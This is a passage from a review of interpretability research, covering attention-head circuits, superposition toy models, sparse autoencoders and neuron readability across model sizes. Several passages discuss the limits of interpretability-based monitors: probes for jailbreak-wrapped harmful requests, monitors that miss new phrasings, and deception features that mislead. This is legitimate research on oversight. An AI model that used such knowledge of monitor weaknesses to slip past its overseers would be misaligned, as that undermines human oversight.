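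Venkatesh's argument that size is not the deciding factor depends on the design of the attention layers. In a standard attention layer, each head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from every position it can attend to. It compares the query with the keys to determine where to attend, then copies the values from there. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer and two sets, so six heads share each set. Engineers adopted this design to save memory when models generate text, and most frontier models now use it or something similar.

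The Pythia models use standard attention, and the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention. The table gives the number of heads Venkatesh had to ablate to do 80% damage. The facts column covers only those facts that all three models in a family answered correctly.

| Model | Right name | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
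| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is larger than any trend with model size within a family. For names and facts, the Pythia models do not show a consistent increase with size. This need not contradict Tigges and colleagues, since a circuit with many parts can have a single weak point.

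Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in how the Qwen models recall facts. Ablating all the heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97.2% in the 1.5-billion model and 92.8% in the 7-billion model. In the smallest model, the most important head was in the fifth layer. Venkatesh concludes that recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck in the first layer somewhere between the two smaller sizes.

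Three models are too few to show how abrupt the change is. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, giving eight ablations for facts in its text but one in its table. A more serious worry is that ablating the bottleneck may damage something the model needs for almost any text, because in both larger Qwen models the most important head for choosing names is in the first layer too. Heads there read little more than the tokens themselves, so they can perform only an early step of either task. Venkatesh checked that ablating heads in other layers did no such harm, but reports no test of whether unrelated abilities survived. Finding that ablating one head breaks a behaviour also reveals little about the steps that produce it.

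All these models are far smaller than frontier models, although another group has applied similar techniques to a multiple-choice task in a model with 70 billion parameters. The choice of tasks may limit the conclusions more than the models' sizes do. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and warned that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

### Other ways of writing the same sentence

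All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates introduce two people and then have one of them give or say something to the other. By studying a circuit found on such sentences, researchers might learn how the model handles the templates but little about how it keeps track of people in ordinary text.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao varied four tasks, for example by adding a third person or changing the syntax. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on one and ran it on the other. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs and in only one direction for 86. On the task with names, they worked both ways for 3 of 21 pairs, none of them in GPT-2 Small, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Qwen2.5-7B. Sensitivity to wording is therefore not limited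 to small models, though these few pairs give no sign that it gets worse with size.

Averaging over many sentences can hide the fact that a circuit combines separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so a single faithful circuit can evidently contain two mechanisms.

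The original circuit for names seems to be such a mixture. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small and found that the circuits formed two clear clusters, depending on which name comes first. The same name mover head copies the answer in both clusters, but it responds to different cues. If the sentence begins with "Jack and Kelly" and the answer is "Kelly", several other heads mark that name as the second item of a pair. If the answer is the first name, the name mover head relies on more general signs of repetition and sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the template instead.

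A language model wrote these descriptions of the cues, so they are suggestive at best. The share of signals that it could describe better than chance fell from 63% in GPT-2 Small to 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A circuit may therefore be harder to understand in the larger model even if it has about as many components.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report similar results for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no connections. They argue that nobody can find a complete circuit for a task, or predict how changing the circuit will affect the model on a new phrasing, because a task can be phrased in endless ways.

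Other recent results are more encouraging. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit for verb agreement on six altered versions of its sentences. The circuit scored 81 to 88% on five of them, about the same as its 83% on the originals. It failed on the sixth, which put an adverb just before the verb. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined how Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate sentences. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of sentences did. In one comparison, the original and reworded circuits shared 74.9% of their connections, compared with under 5% expected by chance. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well could reduce the overlap to 39%.

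Wu and colleagues are probably right that no list of connections will cover every phrasing. But a description of the steps can still apply when the connections differ, as in Franco and colleagues' two clusters, which both end with the same head copying the name. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model reuses components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, although some of the signals passing between them are specific to one language. This distinction matters for safety because a monitor that watches particular connections could fail on a new phrasing even if the model still follows the same steps.

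### The mistakes the circuit does not explain

A circuit can also fail to match the model on the sentences researchers used to find it. GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name in under 1% of cases, too few to affect an average much. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at those cases separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. The 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of those, the circuit chose the correct name.

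One possible explanation is that the mistakes are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. A gap between the two remained on the task with names, but it often narrowed on science questions in larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, one circuit reproduced 54.9% of the mistakes on the harder set of questions and 46.7% of the equally close correct answers.

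Most of the naming mistakes that the original circuit failed to reproduce depended on heads that Wang and colleagues had left out. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some of the added heads changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, which led the model to the wrong name. An engineer investigating one of these mistakes with the original circuit would usually have seen it produce the right name.

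## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, from toy models to production models

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads. MLPs are harder to explain because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active reveals little about what the model is doing.

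According to the superposition hypothesis, a model that needs to represent more features than it has dimensions can let them overlap, so that one neuron helps represent many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. Other researchers then tried to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and less than two years after that paper they were applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

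### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model takes a list of features x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to reconstruct x from h:

h = W · x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Column i of W, written w(i), is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to errors on important features.

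Elhage and colleagues gave a toy model five features to represent in only two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

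To read feature i, the model multiplies h by that feature's direction:

w(i) · h = x(i) · |w(i)|² + Σ x(j) · (w(i) · w(j)), summing over every other feature j

The sum at the end is interference from the other features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The reading for feature 1 is 1. The other four readings should be 0, but they are cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for the two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the two features further away.

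ReLU removes the negative readings, and setting b to −0.31 removes the two false positives. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but the model can compensate by making its vectors about 20% longer.

The scheme fails when certain pairs of features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, the reading for each is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and is inactive, but its reading is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the correction by b, only feature 2 appears in the model's output.

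Such errors matter less when features are sparse, because sparse features are seldom active together. If the five features are independent and each is active 10% of the time, an active feature is the only one active 66% of the time (0.9⁴). At 1% this rises to 96%, and at 50% it falls to 6%. More generally, the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, the probability that it is active, while two particular features are active together with probability p². Making features ten times rarer therefore makes interference between any two of them a hundred times rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, as a result, a model tends to overlap rare or unimportant features and give common or important ones directions that overlap less with others.

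A real model has thousands of dimensions, which makes superposition much easier. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon. Interference from different features also partly cancels. With 20 other features active at equal strength, the total interference is typically around 0.09, and with 300 it is around 0.36. A model can therefore represent a very large number of features as long as few are active at a time.

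Researchers still use this toy model. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, varies the sparsity by setting every input below a threshold to zero. But researchers know the toy model's features because the features are the numbers they feed into it, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They had only a working definition of a feature, as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

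### Separating the features again

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition but gave up, partly because a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. They imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, so finding polysemantic neurons in a model is not enough to show superposition.

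Bricken and colleagues turned instead to recovering the features from an ordinary model with an SAE, a second network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ · (x − c) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d · f + c

Here c and bₑ are lists of constants. The columns of W_d are the learned feature directions, known together as the dictionary. Training minimizes

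|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f(i)

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most activations to zero. Without it, many combinations of features could add up to the same x, so the problem would have no unique answer. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The SAE loss does not measure whether people can understand a feature or whether the model uses it, so Bricken and colleagues had to test for both separately. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

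One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Ablating the feature lowers the probability the model assigns to Arabic text, as expected. No neuron is equivalent to this feature, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random seed, had a matching Arabic feature, and the correlation between the two features was 0.91.

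One author also rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as fairly interpretable. As a control, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Most of that SAE's interpretable features responded to a single token, so the richer features depend on what the transformer has learned as well as on patterns in the text.

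It was harder to judge how much of the MLP's computation the features covered. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss, and a dictionary of 131,072 features kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues concluded that finding the "correct" number of features might matter less than they had expected.

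### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it needed little compute, probably had fewer features to find, and let them calculate each feature's effect on the output almost exactly. They acknowledged that this simplicity made their results less likely to hold in deeper models, although other researchers had already found interpretable features in some deeper models.

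Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied essentially the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to it in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. One feature responded most strongly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. Artificially raising a feature's activity could change the model's behaviour to match the feature's description.

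Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the deception features, since a model can represent lying without ever lying. Labels are a separate problem, because they often describe only a feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. A monitor that treated any activity in such a feature as a sign of its labelled concept would raise many false alarms.

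The following month, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on activity with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. The penalty had shrunk every activation towards zero, even those that should have been strong. They also reduced the number of dead features, which are never active and waste space in the dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, compared with 7% in the one for GPT-4.

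| Model | What the SAE reconstructs | Features | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 4,096 | keeps 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss |
| One-layer transformer | 512 MLP neurons | 131,072 | keeps 94.5% of the MLP's reduction in loss |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, middle layer | 1 to 34 million | explains at least 65% of the variance |
| GPT-4 | residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | recovers 98.2% of the loss |

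The three groups measured quality differently, so their percentages are not comparable. The 98.2% for GPT-4 is particularly misleading, as Gao and colleagues themselves pointed out.

### How much the reconstruction loses

"Loss recovered" compares the damage done by inserting the SAE's reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

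Setting the whole residual stream to zero damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE, and 13 with the residual stream set to zero. The SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, but the increase from 2 to 3 means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 37% of the probability it gave before.

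Gao and colleagues preferred to report the training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued in his series of posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that this was the best result he knew of and that most SAEs probably reduced the equivalent compute to between 1 and 10%, or less. These figures are for an SAE inserted at a single layer. Tracing a circuit of features through the model would require SAEs at several layers, which could reduce the equivalent compute further.

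Loss improves slowly as compute grows, so the compute figure does not mean that the SAE has missed 90% of GPT-4's features. A damaged large model also may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with equal loss. But Bushnaq is right that the small remaining loss matters, because much of what distinguishes a frontier model from its predecessors lies there. Safety researchers are often looking for those rarer and more sophisticated abilities.

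The problem may get worse with size, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Enlarging the dictionary may not be enough, because their best-fitting formula for the error includes a term that depends only on how many features are active at once. According to the formula, with 32 active features, about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain noise or structure other than sparse features.

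Bushnaq proposed one such structure, in which a hypothetical model has directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit reads the "elephant" direction to recall facts about elephants, while another reads "furriness" to predict allergies. The activation vector equals a sum over animals and also equals a sum over attributes, but it doesn't equal the two sums added together, which would be twice as large. An SAE that describes the activations by animal makes the allergy circuit look like 1,000 small connections, and one that describes them by attribute splits the elephant-fact circuit into small connections too, though fewer of them.

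A commenter objected that the attributes are the real features and that an "elephant" is just a common combination of them, so a good dictionary should list only attributes. Bushnaq replied that some circuits would still depend on the elephant direction in particular, and that nobody could recognize those circuits in a description made of attributes. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that even if features are directions, as *Toy Models of Superposition* assumes, there may be no single dictionary that correctly describes a layer.

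Other researchers in the discussion accepted that SAEs lose a lot of performance but did not think this made them useless. One suggested also judging SAEs by whether people can state exactly when each feature is active. Another said the real test was how useful SAEs were for other tasks.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to help the detector work on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

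Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks in the test prompts had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as repeat it in capitals.

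An ordinary linear probe trained on the residual stream scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. A probe using around 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

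The SAE's output lacked some of the information needed to detect harmful intent. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction can therefore look adequate for a task until it is tested on unfamiliar prompts. The team could not tell whether harmful intent was too complicated to express in a few features or whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right ones.

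In the SAEs' favour, they helped to clean the data used for the linear probe. Before the final comparison, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups of prompts well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploration but stopped prioritising research on improving them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simple probes on many datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and corrupted labels. SAE probes won on some datasets but did worse on average in every condition. Choosing from both kinds of probe did not consistently improve results over choosing from several simple methods alone. Simple methods could also match SAEs at spotting flaws in datasets, which weakens that argument for using SAEs.

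In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that vanished when they tried harder to find a good alternative. They add that newer SAEs' better reconstruction may not reliably predict how well they perform on practical tasks. Many earlier successes may have depended on comparing SAEs with weak alternatives.

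The evidence on other uses is more mixed. An Anthropic study of requests related to biological misuse found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes of this kind did not consistently beat other whole-prompt probes. On steering, *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, lists *AxBench*, a paper reporting that simple baselines outperform SAEs, and a response whose title asserts that SAEs can outperform the baselines.

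A more basic criticism is that common measures of SAE quality do not show whether an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another type found only three of the 3,200.

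Korznikov and colleagues then restricted SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by fixing parts of them at random values or keeping them close to those values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on editing facts, compared with 0.72. These similar scores discredit the measures more than they discredit SAEs. They are weaker evidence against SAEs under the mildest restriction, which still let the SAEs learn a good deal. It only required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction could meet that requirement and still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance.

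Defenders of SAEs can answer that most of these experiments tested tasks for which people already had labelled examples. To train a linear probe, someone must first decide what to look for, whereas an SAE can reveal things nobody was looking for, as the question marks showed. Smith and colleagues themselves expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious failures, and pointed to newer designs that had reduced some known flaws. Training large SAEs is also starting to require less hardware. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a research note from the company Goodfire, describes training an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single graphics card. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 was the same size. However, the note used small models, and training an SAE on less hardware does not by itself make its features more accurate.

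### Interference in a small language model

Even a perfect dictionary would not make a model's weights easy to read. Suppose one feature writes the direction u to the residual stream and a later feature reads the direction v. The strength of the connection between them is v · u, which researchers call a virtual weight. When there are far more features than dimensions, some unrelated features must have nonzero virtual weights between them, just as neighbouring features in the pentagon had a dot product of 0.31. These interference weights look like part of the model's algorithm but are irrelevant or harmful to it.

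Researchers at Anthropic had found that many virtual weights in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) went back to a one-layer transformer to study it. The model, with 2.9 million weights and a 256-dimensional residual stream, was small enough for them to measure the effect of individual virtual weights on the loss.

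The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens rather than learned features, so the example is good evidence of interference even for someone who distrusts SAEs.

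To separate interference from useful connections throughout the model, Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. This is slow to measure, so they also used a cheaper score, effectiveness, for how much the weight changes the model's predictions in either direction:

effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Varₚ(a)

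Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and each token counts toward the variance in proportion to its probability p. Even a large weight has an effectiveness near zero if it raises the scores of only those tokens the model already gives almost no probability. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The weight from "IN" to "E" ranked second by effectiveness.

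Large virtual weights can mislead, but for one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to fragments of Chinese characters and were helpful. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but in the middle range, effectiveness could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

Writing out every virtual weight turned the 2.9 million original weights into about 331 million. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of these while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats, and 85% while increasing it by less than 0.1, but far too many remained to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, for a model with a single layer.

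Turner and colleagues concluded that removing interference was necessary but not enough, and that researchers probably need a better set of features for describing the model. They also acknowledged that their scores do not scale well to frontier models. Their experiment is still a good use of a small model, because it confirmed a suspicion about a large model through measurements that would have been impractical on the large one.

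### The idea, the method and the usefulness

The idea of superposition has carried over in part. Turner and colleagues observed the predicted interference in a tiny language model trained on ordinary text. Evidence from production models is less direct, because an SAE built with 34 million features will produce a dictionary of that size whether or not the model has that many. The steering results in Claude 3 Sonnet support the claim that at least some features are directions, but they are much weaker evidence that a layer's activations are a sum over one fixed list of features. A 2026 study of single neurons disputes superposition altogether.

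Nearly the same sparse autoencoder equations produced recognizable features in a one-layer model and in GPT-4, so the method carried over to that extent. The features did not fully account for the activations of either model, and larger models need larger dictionaries of features to reach the same accuracy. An engineer who searches a dictionary for a dangerous concept and finds nothing therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

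The practical usefulness of SAEs carried over least to larger models. When researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, a linear probe usually takes less compute than an SAE and is at least as accurate. SAEs could still plausibly suggest what to look for, and audits of models with hidden problems test this more fairly than probing does.

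## Whether single neurons can be read in models of every size

Reading a model's neurons directly would avoid the second network and the reconstruction error that come with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers began with neurons but had mostly given up on them by 2023. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake and that neurons in large modern models are much easier to read than the field had assumed.

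### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. Bricken and colleagues describe it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons in language models received low interpretability scores in 2023 studies. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. A model then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

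According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, OpenAI's method of using a language model to describe neurons worked worse on larger models, which suggested that neurons become harder to read as models grow. But stronger explainer models wrote better descriptions, so the poorer results were partly due to the explainer models' limitations.

For image models, however, there was some reason to hope that single neurons would be easier to read in larger models, because with more units, each one could serve fewer purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

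Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The study collected over 130,000 responses covering 767 units. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Their accuracy fell sharply when the two new photographs were less extreme examples of strong and weak activation. Accuracy was no higher for larger models or for models trained on larger datasets. It was slightly lower for two recent designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than for GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model tested.

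### Retraining the old image models

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had co-written "Zoom In" and started OpenAI's project on describing neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread its own famous examples. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose stated mission, in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, is to advance and apply the science of interpretability. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people can understand large models, although it has also invested in sparse autoencoders, which Cammarata thinks are mostly unnecessary.

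Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers had studied it partly by generating images that activate it as strongly as possible. These images tended to have whiskers and fur because the training photographs included so many animals. Cammarata kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. The neuron turned out to respond to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame or the front of a car, and round shapes suppressed it.

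Cammarata blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. After the architecture changed but the model size and training data stayed the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

This seems to conflict with the results for ConvNeXt, which Leiphone names as one of the newer designs whose last layer is over 99% readable, but the two studies measured different things. Cammarata's figure is for the last layer only and relies on improved tools and an expert's judgement. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers and tested members of the public, who had only 18 images to judge from. Repeating their experiment on Cammarata's retrained models would show how much of the improvement non-experts can see.

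The retrained models also give the cleanest evidence on size, because Cammarata trained versions of one architecture across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons were broadly readable at every size and became more specific as the models grew. A small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition, in which a model that runs out of room packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Leiphone reports that the experiment shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was readable but broader than before, and did not mix unrelated features as superposition would predict. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

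This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, features overlapped only when they were rare, and curves appear in almost every photograph. The toy model therefore predicts little superposition in a layer that detects curves. A layer whose features are rare would be a better test.

### How unrelated things come to share a neuron

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

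Someone monitoring a model could infer more about a neuron under recursive generalization than under superposition. In superposition, features share a neuron only because they seldom interfere, so an engineer who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the others. If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, an engineer who knows a neuron's main function has some chance of guessing the functions that developed from it.

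A chain with enough steps can connect almost anything, so a researcher who already knows that a neuron responds to both rapeseed flowers and broccoli can easily invent a path between them. Watching a neuron acquire its offshoots during training, as Cammarata has done, is better evidence than a path proposed afterwards, and predicting an offshoot before looking for it would be better still.

### What counts as one job

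Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 and the one-layer model, a neuron's strong activations are all positive. Most recent language models use gated neurons, each of which multiplies two quantities:

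a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the layer's input vector, and g and u are two lists of the neuron's weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

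*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong activations at a neuron's two poles pick out nearly perpendicular input directions. The poles can therefore have unrelated jobs, so it is reasonable to examine them separately. However, the 90% figure is a share of poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9²) would have one main job at each pole.

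The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One of Cammarata's neurons responds most strongly to the Titanic, and its weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. Considering only strong activations in some smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. The figure depends too on what counts as "one job", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata thinks the exact number matters little and kept it because early readers wanted one.

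To measure the effect of weak activations, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which are networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably less so when it sampled from the whole range. Cammarata is therefore probably right about neurons when they are most active, while the older view still describes much of what they do otherwise.

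The same study contains independent evidence that neurons are meaningful units. A transcoder can learn features in any direction, but many of the features it learns are near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies account for 57.9% of all feature activity in the 1-billion-weight model and 82.8% in the 27-billion-weight model. Some of this rise may come from the study's design, since the transcoders stayed the same size while the models gained neurons. The copies are much less common in early layers.

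### Describing neurons well enough to predict them

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

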